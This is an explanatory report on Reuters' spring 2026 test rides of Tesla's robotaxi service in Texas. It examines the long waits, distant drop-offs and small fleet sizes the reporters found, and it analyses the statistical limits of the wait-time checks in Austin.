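# Reuters test rides of Tesla robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston, May 2026

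## What was Tesla's robotaxi service when Reuters tested it?

On 12 May 2026, the news agency Reuters published *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, an account of its reporters' attempts to use Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas. In Dallas and Houston, they encountered long waits and periods when no cars were available, and some rides in Dallas ended a long walk from the destination. In Austin, where the service had run for almost a year, a reporter spent three weeks in April checking wait times.

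A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers hail by app and pay to ride in. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, calls its service Robotaxi. In the spring of 2026 the fleet consisted of Model Y sport utility vehicles, which Tesla also sells to the public. Levin reported in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026) that, according to Musk, the Austin cars are mechanically identical to customers' cars but run a more advanced version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. Owners who use the ordinary version still have to watch the road. A footnote in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, states that this version "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

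### From the request to the drop-off point

A rider books a robotaxi much like an Uber, by opening the Robotaxi app, signing in with a Tesla account and entering a destination. The rider and the destination must both be within the service area, or geofence, the mapped zone where the app offers rides. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, the app then shows a fare and an estimated wait, and the rider decides whether to confirm. The car may arrive later than estimated, and a booking can fall through. When no car is available, the rider sees a message such as "no rides available nearby", which Reuters quoted from its Dallas test, and can only try again.

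The service ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to *Tesla’s Robotaxi App Just Landed on Android* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla North. The app worked only on iPhones until the Android version launched in April, so Android users could not book rides during the first few days of service in Dallas and Houston.

After the rider confirms, the car heads for a pickup point, and the app notifies the rider when it is close. The car waits there for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. The rider checks the number plate against the one in the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride". Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* prohibit anyone from sitting in the driver's seat or trying to take over through the wheel or pedals. They also ban equipment meant to measure the car or collect information about it, so a reporter who follows them relies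 mainly on what the app displays and what a passenger can see.

Riders can get help during a trip using two buttons, which appear on the car's touchscreen and in the app. "Support" connects the rider to a Tesla representative, who speaks through the car. "Pull Over" makes the car stop at the nearest safe place, and a representative then contacts the rider. Tesla explains in *Get Support With Robotaxi* that the car also connects to staff automatically when it detects a collision. Riders can change their drop-off location in the app, according to Tesla's description of it in Apple's App Store.

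The drop-off point, where the car lets the rider out, may differ from the destination the rider entered. Tesla warns riders in its terms of service, as quoted by Slashdot, that they "may not always be delivered to their intended destinations", and it reserves the right to modify or cancel a ride at its discretion. The quoted warning doesn't include how often this happens or how far riders might have to walk, though both affect whether the taxi is useful.

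### Staff in the car and staff outside it

A driverless ride, which Tesla calls "unsupervised", has no Tesla employee in the car. On other rides, a Tesla employee called a safety monitor rides along to watch the driving and can intervene. In Austin, the monitors initially sat in the front passenger seat, and Electrek reported that they had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over.

Staff outside the car can help during a driverless ride. This remote assistance ranges from answering a rider's question to directing or driving the vehicle. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey opened an investigation into the practice and wrote to seven companies, including Tesla. The resulting report describes off-site workers who help self-driving cars through difficult situations, and it presents their existence as largely unknown to the public.

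In its reply, a letter dated 26 March 2026, Tesla went further than its rivals and said its remote staff may briefly take direct control of a car as a last resort, when other interventions have failed. According to TechSpot, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it at up to 10 mph once the driving system has granted them access. Other companies' remote staff sometimes tell the software how to get unstuck, but letting them drive is more unusual, as Engadget noted in *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*.

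Those speeds are too low for remote staff to drive a robotaxi across town, so the arrangement is for cars that are stuck. If a passenger calls for help and the car then gets through the difficulty, the passenger can't tell whether the software managed it alone, which complicates any account of the ride. Tesla calls the people who answer the "Support" button its Customer Support team and does not explain in its rider guide whether they can also direct the car.

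### From Austin to Dallas and Houston

Tesla opened the service in Austin on 22 June 2025 to an invited group that included well-known promoters of the company. According to Fortune (2025), the pilot was small. Musk had wanted only around a dozen cars at first, and the rides stayed within part of southern Austin. Each ride cost a flat $4.20, and a safety monitor always sat in the front passenger seat. Two of the rides that promoters streamed live lasted three and five minutes.

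In July 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of the year. At that point, Austin was still the only city where Tesla offered what it called robotaxi rides with nobody at the wheel. Tesla had also started a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car had a human driver, and Tesla had not applied for the California permit to test without one, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla's investor documents count the Bay Area as part of its Robotaxi business, but Reuters left it out when it wrote in May that the service remained confined to three Texas cities.

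The first driverless rides for the public began in Austin on 22 January 2026, seven months after the launch. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving, wrote that the company was starting with "a few" driverless cars among a larger number with monitors and would raise the share over time. Levin noted that a second car appeared to be following the robotaxi in one rider's video, so Tesla may still have been watching some of those trips closely.

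From then until Reuters tested the service, some Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and others didn't. Accounts differ on where the monitors sat by then. Axios, in *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*, reported in April 2026 that most Austin cars had a safety driver "behind the wheel", whereas Reuters reported in May that the remaining monitors sat in the front passenger seat. Both agree that customers could get a ride with or without a monitor.

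Tesla expanded the service to Dallas and Houston on Saturday 18 April 2026. It announced on X, Musk's social network, that Robotaxi was "now rolling out" in the two cities. The post included two videos of Model Ys driving with nobody in the front seats and two maps of the service areas. Musk reposted it and urged people to try the service. Shah and Roy (2026), in *Tesla Expands Full Robotaxi Service to Dallas, Houston*, noted that Tesla did not give the fleet size or prices.

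The videos are decent evidence that Tesla could run a car in each city with its front seats empty, but they don't show how many cars it was running. Without that number, passengers could not estimate how long they would wait for a ride. Tesla's quarterly report four days later added little. Its table of cities listed Austin, Dallas and Houston all as "Ramping Unsupervised", though Austin had had the service for ten months and the other two for less than a week. Outsiders had to rely on Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that estimates fleets, service areas and availability from public sightings and app data. It counted two cars in Houston at the launch.

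### A downtown zone and a suburban one

The two new service areas were about the same size but had little else in common. Tesla's Houston zone covered roughly 24 square miles, and Axios, using Robotaxi Tracker, placed it nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown. It included the suburbs of Jersey Village and Willowbrook and a 5.5-mile stretch of the road FM 1960. Residents could use the service for local errands but not to reach jobs, hospitals or stadiums in the city centre. Axios asked Tesla why it had started in the suburbs but got no answer.

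In Dallas, the zone ran from downtown north to Northwest Highway, according to Dallas Innovates in *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston* (2026), and included the wealthy enclave of Highland Park. Accounts differ on how much of downtown it covered. Axios put all of downtown inside the boundary, while The Dallas Express wrote of "parts of downtown Dallas". Dallas City Hall, a downtown landmark where a Reuters reporter asked to go, was inside the zone on the map Tesla had posted.

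Because of this difference, the Dallas and Houston tests are not directly comparable. The Dallas reporter could request trips into a dense centre ringed by freeways, the kind of trip many people take a taxi for, while the Houston reporter could request only local trips in a suburb. Austin's zone covered 244 square miles, about ten times the area of either, so riders there had far more places to go.

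### Waymo, the rival already in all three cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business. It began driverless rides around Phoenix in 2018 and came to Austin in 2025. It opened to its first public riders in Dallas and Houston on 24 February 2026, eight weeks before Tesla's expansion, according to its announcement, *Ready to Ride* (2026). Its Houston zone was about as large as Tesla's, at about 25 square miles according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026), but it was in the middle of the city and covered downtown, Midtown, Montrose and the Heights.

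Tesla's service was easier to join than Waymo's. Anyone inside the zone who had the app could request a car, while Waymo invited riders from a waiting list in the two cities. The Dallas list lasted until 4 August 2026, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends* (2026). Limiting the number of people who can request rides makes it easier to keep waits short, so any comparison of the two services in spring 2026 has to account for this difference.

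Waymo and Tesla also enter new cities differently. Waymo makes high-definition maps of the streets and tests there at length before it carries the public. Electrek reported that Waymo tested in Austin for six months with a safety driver and another six without one. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that it trains to drive in general. CTV News reported in July 2026 that Musk had called this "a general solution that works anywhere" before the Austin launch.

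Musk explained the reasoning on an investor call in April 2025, which Rev transcribed as *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He argued that a car that depends on a precise map of a neighbourhood stops working when the neighbourhood changes, and that the sensors used with such maps are expensive. In his view, software that has learned to drive from cameras avoids both problems, and once it works in a few American cities it should work in all of them, with regulatory approval the only remaining obstacle. If he is right, Tesla can skip most of the city-by-city preparation that slows Waymo, and its service should spread quickly after the first few successes.

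On the same call, though, he saw value in adjusting the software to particular regions, giving blizzards as an example. A year later, he said Tesla would probably release driverless software for owners' cars place by place, once it was satisfied that each area was safe. His reasons included complex intersections and bad road markings, according to Alvarez's transcript of the call, *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). This approach is much closer to Waymo's practice than "works anywhere" suggests, though it still doesn't involve a detailed map.

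A company with a general technology could still choose to open one district at a time, so Tesla's limited service areas do not refute Musk's claim. The Dallas and Houston launches were a stronger test of the claim than Austin's, because Tesla offered driverless rides in both cities from the start. In Austin, it had kept a monitor in every car for the first seven months.

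## What happened when reporters hailed cars in Dallas and Houston?

Norihiko Shirouzu in Dallas, Chris Kirkham in Los Angeles and Evan Garcia in Austin share the byline on the Reuters story, and Sheila Dang is credited with additional reporting in Houston. Reuters doesn't say who took each ride, but Shirouzu presumably rode in Dallas and Dang in Houston, since each is the only reporter credited in that city.

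Reuters did not give an exact date for either test. The main Dallas trip took place on "a recent Monday", one of four between the launch and the story's publication, the first of which was only two days into the service. The Houston test took place on a weeknight. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, and the only explanation from the company's side came from a support agent who spoke to the Dallas reporter during his trip.

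### From Southern Methodist University to City Hall

The Dallas reporter wanted to go from Southern Methodist University to Dallas City Hall, about 5 miles south. The main road into downtown is a freeway, North Central Expressway, and Reuters put the typical drive at 20 minutes. He requested a car at 4:55 p.m. and got a notice of "high service demand". He kept trying for the next half hour, and each time he saw either that notice or "no rides available nearby". After he had searched for 36 minutes, the app offered him a car with a 19-minute wait.

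Once he was on board, the car took surface streets downtown instead of the expressway, and the ride lasted nearly 35 minutes. It dropped him off at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. Around the time of his first request, Uber showed an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride for the same trip.

Reuters gave only the starting time, so the later clock times below come from adding up the stages.

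| Stage | Tesla robotaxi | Time at end of stage | Uber's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a car | 36 minutes | 5:31 p.m. | – |
| Waiting for the car | 19 minutes | 5:50 p.m. | 8 minutes |
| Riding | nearly 35 minutes | about 6:25 p.m. | 22 minutes |
| Walking to City Hall | 15 minutes | about 6:40 p.m. | – |
| Total | about 105 minutes | | 30 minutes |

By these figures, the reporter reached the drop-off point after 90 minutes and the door after about 105. Reuters wrote that the trip took "nearly two hours" but did not list what it counted. The difference may be time spent getting into the car and talking to the support agent, or Reuters may have rounded up. It is also unclear whether 19 minutes was the app's estimate or the actual wait. If the car arrived later than estimated, the total would be closer to two hours.

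The robotaxi trip took about 75 minutes longer than Uber's estimate. Finding and waiting for a car accounted for 47 of those minutes, the walk for 15 and the slower drive for 13. A passenger who had taken the Uber at 4:55 p.m. would have reached City Hall at about 5:25, before the Tesla app offered the reporter a car. Walking the whole 5 miles at 3 mph would have taken 100 minutes, slightly less than the robotaxi trip.

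The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla because it sets a completed trip against Uber's estimate. The Uber could have come late or hit heavy traffic, as it was close to rush hour. But it would have had to run 75 minutes over its estimate to take as long as the Tesla.

Reuters compared times but not prices, where Tesla had an advantage. Dallas Innovates, citing multiple reports, wrote that Tesla's introductory fares were about half those of its competitors. In Houston, five rides recorded in the first days cost an average of $11.34 for a typical trip of 6 miles, according to EnergyCapital's *On The Road*. At that rate, the trip to City Hall would have cost between $9 and $10. If competitors charged twice as much, the reporter saved about the same amount but spent an extra hour and a quarter.

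### A destination inside the map that the car did not reach

The reporter pressed the "Support" button to ask about the drop-off. An agent said that the area was "restricted" and added, "We're still in the beta version." A beta version is a product still being tested with real users. Reuters also concluded that the service in the two cities was still in "a beta-testing phase".

Yet City Hall was inside the service area on Tesla's own map, and the app had accepted the trip. Together with the agent's answer, this suggests that the zone had limits the published map did not show, so the app could accept a trip to a place even if the car could not stop near it. The agent did not explain who had restricted the area or whether the restriction was permanent. A support worker's remark to one passenger is also weaker evidence of Tesla's policy than a company statement.

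On 24 April, Dallas assistant city manager Rastogi (2026) sent the mayor and council a memo, *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services*, with a map of the initial service area. Rastogi told them that Tesla had met first responders and transport staff before the launch and intended to cover all of Dallas over time. The text of the memo does not mention any part of the zone that the cars could not serve.

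The reporter then booked rides to two other places downtown. Both times the app showed a drop-off point about 15 minutes' walk from the destination, or roughly three-quarters of a mile. The walk to City Hall was about as long, so the problem affected all three downtown destinations the reporter tried.

For these two bookings, the app showed the drop-off point, so a rider who looked closely would know about the walk. Reuters did not report whether the app also showed it for the City Hall trip. The reporter may have questioned the support agent because the parking lot surprised him, or he may only have wanted an explanation.

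On one ride to a downtown farmers' market, the car stopped across a freeway from the market, and the suggested walking route went under overpasses that the reporter described as strewn with trash and smelling of urine. A 15-minute walk under a freeway could put off anyone who is alone after dark or carrying shopping, even if a walk of the same length along a shopping street would only be an inconvenience.

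### The left turn

On another Dallas ride, the car failed four times to make the same left turn. The turn was in front of a freeway off-ramp, where "do not enter" signs warn drivers not to go up the ramp the wrong way. Each time, the car went straight instead, then circled the block with a series of right turns.

The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterwards the car made the turn. Reuters did not establish whether the attendant had helped. Since the car did turn, the signs probably did not forbid it. Reuters suggested that the unusual layout had confused the car, which is a reasonable guess, but the reporter had no access to the car's data.

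The Reuters account seems to describe three rides by the Dallas reporter: one to City Hall, one to the farmers' market and one with the missed turn, which may have been the other downtown booking. If the missed turn happened on a separate trip, there could have been four. Reuters gave a full set of times only for the City Hall trip. It also did not say whether a safety monitor was in the car, though the reporter twice turned to remote staff for help, which suggests that he was riding without one.

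### An earlier passenger with similar trouble

Chris Ramos, a Dallas resident who posts on X as TexasTSLA, had a similar experience on the launch weekend. He is not a journalist, and as a Tesla enthusiast he had little reason to make the service look bad. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) drew on his videos and his comments to Business Insider.

Ramos waited almost two hours for a car. It mostly handled city streets smoothly. At one red light, though, it did not turn right, apparently because of a sign, and a driver behind honked four times before going around. The car then missed an exit and ended up on a highway, where it slowed down as traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph and displayed a message that it was finding a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke within seconds.

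Later the car tried to drop Ramos off 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times. Support staff took over and spent several minutes trying to get it to the right place. The operator asked Ramos whether he could change the destination on the screen himself. That screen had also frozen on an "exit safely" message while the car was moving at 40 mph. The ride covered about 11 miles in 54 minutes and cost around $18. Ramos told Business Insider he would not recommend the service to his grandmother.

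The OECD's incident database also has an entry on the episode, *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), but its AI-generated summary adds no new witness account. Ramos's ride is useful because the Reuters reporter had milder versions of the same problems: a long search for a car, a drop-off well short of the destination, and a car that circled until around the time a person got involved. The Reuters account includes nothing like the highway incident, which was the most dangerous part of either account.

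### One ride in Houston

The Houston reporter managed to get one ride in the suburban zone. Reuters did not report the wait time, route or drop-off point, so it is unclear whether riders in Houston also had to walk the last part of their trips.

When she tried to book again, the app showed the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the ride. She spent the next 30 minutes looking for another robotaxi, found none available, and took an Uber to her destination.

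A cancellation can be worse for a passenger than the messages the Dallas reporter saw, such as "no rides available nearby", because a passenger who expects a car has little reason to look for another way to travel until the ride is cancelled. Reuters did not report how long the app took to cancel the ride or whether it gave a reason.

The same car turned up twice, which is consistent with Robotaxi Tracker's count of two cars in Houston at the launch. EnergyCapital, citing an online tracker, reported on the Monday after the launch that one of the two had a human monitor in the driver's seat. Reuters did not mention whether anyone from Tesla was in the car the Houston reporter rode in.

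## What did three weeks of checks in Austin show, and how reliable are the tests?

For three weeks in April 2026, a Reuters reporter in Austin checked the wait for a Tesla robotaxi eight times a day, from morning through evening. The story describes no ride in the city, so the figures are probably the app's estimates rather than actual waiting times.

Reuters found that the wait exceeded 15 minutes about half of the time and was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of checks. No cars were available in 27% of cases. Reuters also reported that waits in Austin can exceed half an hour.

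These are the only figures in the story that could show how often the service failed riders. How much they show depends on the sample size, what the percentages are out of, and what the reporter recorded at each check.

### How precise is the 27%?

Reuters did not publish the total number of checks. Eight a day for 21 days would make 168, of which 27%, or about 45, found no car. If the reporter took weekends off, there were 120 checks, and about 32 found no car.

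Another three weeks of checks would have given a somewhat different percentage just by chance. If every check were independent of the others, the 95% margin of error for 168 checks would be

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 168) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points either way, giving a range of 20% to 34%.

The checks were probably not independent, though, because two checks on the same day share the same weather and often the same number of cars on the road. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check*, from February 2026, reported that Tesla's Austin service shut down when it rained. If it still did so in April, one wet afternoon could have produced several no-car results in a row, and those after the first would have added little information.

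Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of checks per day and ρ is the correlation between two checks on the same day. Nobody can calculate ρ without the raw data. If it were 0.2, a modest value, the 168 checks would be equivalent to only 70 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 10 points. In the extreme case, all eight checks on a day would always give the same result, leaving 21 independent observations and a margin of 19 points.

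The margin also doesn't show whether April was a typical month. In February, Electrek found on Robotaxi Tracker that the Austin service had been available for only 19% of its operating hours over the previous two days. In the Reuters checks, a car was available 73% of the time. The service may have improved a lot in between, or those two days may have been unusually bad. The headlines in Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* (2026) and earlier updates suggest that availability in Austin rose and fell from week to week. It "rebounded sharply" one week, and in another Austin had the weakest change of the markets compared.

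If Reuters' three weeks of checks in April were consecutive, they included April 18, when Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston. Reuters did not split its results by week, so they can't show whether the service in Austin got better or worse around the launch.

### What "about half of the time" could mean

A rider would most like to know the chance of getting a car soon. The published figures do not settle this, because Reuters did not explain how it treated the checks that found no car when it calculated the share of waits over 15 minutes. There are three possible readings:

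| What "about half" refers to | Car within 15 minutes | Car in more than 15 minutes | No car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all checks, with no-car checks counted separately | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Half of the checks that found a car | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Half of all checks, with no-car checks counted as long waits | 50% | 23% | 27% |

The percentages are rounded, so the second row adds up to 101. "About half" is also approximate, and a difference of a few points would change the first two columns.

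The third reading, the most favorable to Tesla, fits poorly with the 25-minute figure. If no-car checks counted as long waits, they alone would make up 27% of all checks, already "more than one-quarter". Almost none of the cars offered would then need to have been 25 minutes away or more, and the second result would mostly repeat the third. Reuters more likely counted no-car checks and long waits separately, which puts the chance of a car within 15 minutes between 23% and 37%. Even on the third reading, that chance was no better than about 50%.

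The first two readings also imply different waits when cars were available. On the first, about two-thirds of the estimates were over 15 minutes. On the second, half were, so the median estimate was about 15 minutes. A rider might accept the waits implied by the second reading in exchange for a cheap fare, if a car was available at all.

The 27% is easier to interpret. Reuters wrote "27% of cases", which Electrek restated as 27% of checks, and no other reading seems plausible. Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026), an article from TheStreet, wrongly stated that waits were "at least 25 minutes late" more than a quarter of the time. Reuters published no figures on cars arriving after their estimated time.

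### What the checks could not capture

Reuters did not report where the reporter set the pickup point. In a service area as large as Austin's, waits near the centre could differ a lot from waits at the edge. If all the checks used one address, they measured the service only at that address. If the reporter moved around, some of the variation in waits came from the pickup location rather than the time of the check.

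The results are not split by hour either, so readers can't tell whether waits of 25 minutes would be a problem only at rush hour or all day. The checks also ended in the evening, before the late-night service. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* treats the Austin service as running around the clock since December 2025, although Tesla North gave its hours as 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. Both schedules include late-night hours that the checks did not cover.

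It is also unclear whether "no cars" covered both messages that stopped the Dallas reporter from booking. If the Austin reporter counted only "no rides available nearby" and not "high service demand", the app blocked bookings more than 27% of the time.

A single check can't show how long a shortage lasts. If it finds no car, the app might offer one a minute later or not for an hour. In Dallas, a check at 4:55 p.m. would have found no car, and one 36 minutes later would have found a 19-minute wait. Neither result alone shows that the rider needed 55 minutes to search and wait. The Austin estimates leave out time spent searching, so they understate the delay for anyone who starts looking during a shortage.

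Reuters also did not compare the estimates with actual arrivals. According to Robotaxi Tracker, a 6-minute estimate could refer to an idle car 6 minutes away, a car that will finish another ride in 4 minutes and then drive for 2, or a car that is moving to a new position. In the second case, a slow drop-off would make the car late. Tesla could also be padding its estimates, in which case cars would tend to arrive early. Some cars never arrive, as happened when the Houston reporter's booking was cancelled.

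The largest gap in the Austin data is that Reuters published no matching checks of Waymo or Uber there. Its figures therefore can't show how much of the delay was specific to Tesla and how much came from busy hours or traffic that affected every service.

The Star-Telegram article, citing the Austin American-Statesman, put the average wait for a Waymo booked through Uber at about three to six minutes normally and 10 to 15 minutes at peak times. The newspaper's reporters got two Tesla waits, of 29 and 13 minutes. The Waymo waits are much shorter than Reuters' figures off-peak but much closer to them at peak times, so the comparison depends on how many of the Reuters checks fell in peak hours.

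Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies made a more direct comparison in February 2026, using Tesla and Uber in Austin over the same two days. They took 15 rides with Tesla and 19 through Uber, 14 of them in Waymos, within the zones where both companies' self-driving cars operated. According to Asianet Newsable, they found Tesla's waits significantly longer, though its fares were about 60% below those of UberX, Uber's standard service. The test was short and took place two months before the Reuters checks. In June, Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported that a Bloomberg reporter in Austin had also waited up to 30 minutes. Reuters' results are therefore unlikely to have come only from an unlucky address or a bad few weeks.

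### What a handful of rides can prove

The Dallas and Houston tests are a different kind of evidence, which establishes that certain failures happened. The single trip to City Hall is enough to show that Tesla's cars did not reach every address inside its published map. Reuters reported a starting time, a route and a support agent's statements, and Tesla did not respond when it had the chance to dispute them.

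The rides can't show how often such failures happened. All three downtown destinations in Dallas involved a walk of about 15 minutes. But even if only 37% of downtown destinations had this problem, a reporter who picked three at random would find it at all three about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The reporter also didn't pick them at random, and a single restriction on part of downtown could explain all three walks.

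One of the two Houston bookings led to a ride, and the other was cancelled. With so few bookings, the 95% range for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The half-hour search that followed is further evidence of a shortage that evening, but its repeated attempts were even less independent of one another than the Austin checks.

Reuters may also have taken rides that it did not describe. It wrote that drop-off points were far from the destination "on some rides", which suggests that others ended closer. Reporters have more reason to write about a car that misses the same turn four times than about one that turns normally. Readers can't work out a failure rate without a count of all the rides.

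Timing also limits the conclusions. The main Dallas trip began near rush hour, and the tests in both cities took place within weeks of the launch. Chris Ramos's trouble makes it less likely that the Reuters reporter in Dallas was simply unlucky, but Ramos rode on the opening weekend, so neither account shows how the cars performed after Tesla had run them there for several months.

### How to run a stronger test

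A better test would start with a list of pickup points and destinations, chosen before the first check and spread across the whole zone. The testers would also note the weather and fix the times in advance, including weekends and late nights. Otherwise, they might check more often when they expected trouble or when it suited them.

Robotaxi Tracker already did part of this. According to Futurism's *Small Time*, its creator, Texas A&M engineering student Ethan McKanna, reverse-engineered Tesla's app. Briefly's *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort* quotes him as saying that his server requested estimates every five minutes at about ten points. That is 288 rounds a day, compared with eight checks by the Reuters reporter. The site counts a location as available only if the app returns a wait in minutes, so "high service demand" counts as unavailable. It averages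 waits only over the times when a car is available and publishes availability separately, which avoids the confusion over "about half". But as of 11 April 2026, a week before Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, the site collected Tesla's wait times only in Austin and the Bay Area.

At each point, the testers would request the same trip from Tesla and its rivals within a minute or two of each other. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing services, has done this on a large scale in the Bay Area. *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, 2026) reported that Obi had analysed nearly 95,000 rides from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026. Tesla's average wait was nearly 16 minutes, against three to six for Waymo, Uber and Lyft, according to Sherwood News. The same method would work in Texas, although the Bay Area result doesn't apply there because Tesla's Bay Area cars had human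 drivers.

A later analysis by Obi (2026) used customers' searches for their own trips. These searches show where and when people want to travel, but checks from fixed points can also find gaps in places that riders may have given up on. A good test could use both. Riders in Austin book Waymo's cars through Uber, so the testers would also have to record which kind of car Uber sent.

When the app offered no car, the testers would keep trying until it did and record the whole search. They would also need to take some of the rides, chosen at random, to compare the estimated pickup time with the actual one and measure the walk from the drop-off point to the door. They could do this with a watch and a phone map, and would not need the measuring equipment that Tesla's rider rules forbid. Fifty rides would be enough to estimate the share of distant drop-offs to within about 14 percentage points,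 assuming the rides were independent. The rides would cost less than $600 in total at the average fare recorded in Houston's first days, though the waiting could take a reporter many days.

Narrowing the margin for availability to 3 points would take about 840 independent checks, five times as many as Reuters made. Spreading the 168 checks over more days would also narrow the margin. At two checks a day for 12 weeks, with the same correlation of 0.2, it would be about 7 points instead of 10.

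Automated checks became harder soon after the Reuters story appeared. By 27 May 2026, Robotaxi Tracker's *Live wait times* page for Austin showed no current figures, with a notice that "the provider is blocking data collection". While that lasted, outsiders had to check wait times by hand in the app, as the Reuters reporter had done.

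## Why were waits long and cars often unavailable?

Tesla had very few cars for the areas it served. With a small fleet, the nearest free car is often far away, and all the cars are busy at once more often than in a large fleet with the same workload per car. This could explain much of the long waits and unavailability that the Reuters reporters encountered, although charging, operating hours and heavy demand may have contributed.

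### How many cars Tesla had in Texas

For Austin, Reuters relied on a slideshow by city officials, who put Tesla's fleet at about 50 cars and Waymo's at more than 250. The slides were probably from a council briefing on 29 April. The agenda, *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (City of Austin, 2026), lists a presentation on self-driving cars and emergency services whose speakers included William White, the police lieutenant Reuters quoted. Bray's *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2025), an earlier set of city slides, listed about 20 Teslas and more than 100 Waymos in August 2025. Both fleets had grown to roughly two and a half times their August size in under nine months.

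Most other counts came from sightings. When Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, Axios reported that only about a dozen of its Austin cars were driverless. Axios also cited Robotaxi Tracker's count of two cars in Houston, but Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* said each new city had started with one. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) and Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* used later figures from the same tracker.

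From 28 May, Texas also published a register of self-driving cars. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported its first count, and Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) gave one from mid-June.

| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Texas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 18 April | Cars in service | more than 40 | – | 2 | – | Axios |
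| Late April | Driverless cars seen so far | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 | Electrek |
| Late April | Driverless cars seen in the past week | – | – | – | about 17 | Electrek |
| Late April or early May | Cars in service, according to city officials | about 50 | – | – | – | Reuters |
| 13 May | Driverless cars on Robotaxi Tracker | 27 | 5 | 6 | 39 | CleanTechnica |
| Late May | Driverless cars seen in the past week | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 | Electrek |
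| 28 May | Registered cars | – | – | – | 42 | Insurance Journal |
| 9 June | Registered cars | – | – | – | 59 | Insurance Journal |
| Mid-June | Registered cars | – | – | – | 69 | Axios |

CleanTechnica's city figures add up to 38 rather than 39. It also reported 48 Teslas carrying riders in Austin, with or without a monitor, which is close to the city's "about 50".

Electrek's late-May headline about a shrinking fleet was based partly on a mismatched comparison between the 20 driverless cars seen in the previous week and the 25 seen up to late April. The weekly figure for late April was about 17, so by the weekly count the driverless fleet had grown slightly. CleanTechnica did not give a time window for its figure of 39, so it is hard to say whether the number of driverless cars fell in the second half of May.

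Robotaxi Tracker can also miss cars, because it lists only those that people have spotted or ridden in and reported. Later in 2026, its founder, Ethan McKanna, revised the site's sources after some figures had lagged. According to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, the site had been showing 28 active driverless cars in six markets, and McKanna then identified nearly twice that many in Austin alone. The spring counts could be too low for the same reason. But even if Dallas and Houston had twice as many cars as the tracker showed, each city would have had only about six to twelve.

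Cars were scarce because Tesla was prepared to put only some of its vehicles into service, which Musk attributed to caution about safety. Tesla builds the Model Y itself, and in mid-May the tracker classed 56 of its cars in Austin as inactive and another 38 as a test fleet. Those 38 were all Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi.

### What the Texas register counts

Before the register, outsiders had no official statewide count. Texas required self-driving cars to have little more than cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws, and state law barred cities from regulating them. Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods commercially in cars without a human driver. The last of the detailed rules took effect on 27 February 2026, and the requirement became enforceable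 on 28 May, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

To get an authorisation, a company must acknowledge that its cars can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can reach a safe state on their own if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan that tells police, firefighters and ambulance crews how to deal with the cars. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* covers vehicles capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation on the industry's scale. A Level 4 car can drive without a human on board, though perhaps only in certain places or conditions. The Next Web (2026) noted that companies certify this themselves.

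On the first day, the register listed 42 Teslas, 577 Waymos and 317 vehicles from Avride, a smaller operator, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026). By 9 June, Tesla had 59 and Waymo more than 600. Tesla's registered fleet grew much faster later in the year, reaching 1,507 in November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

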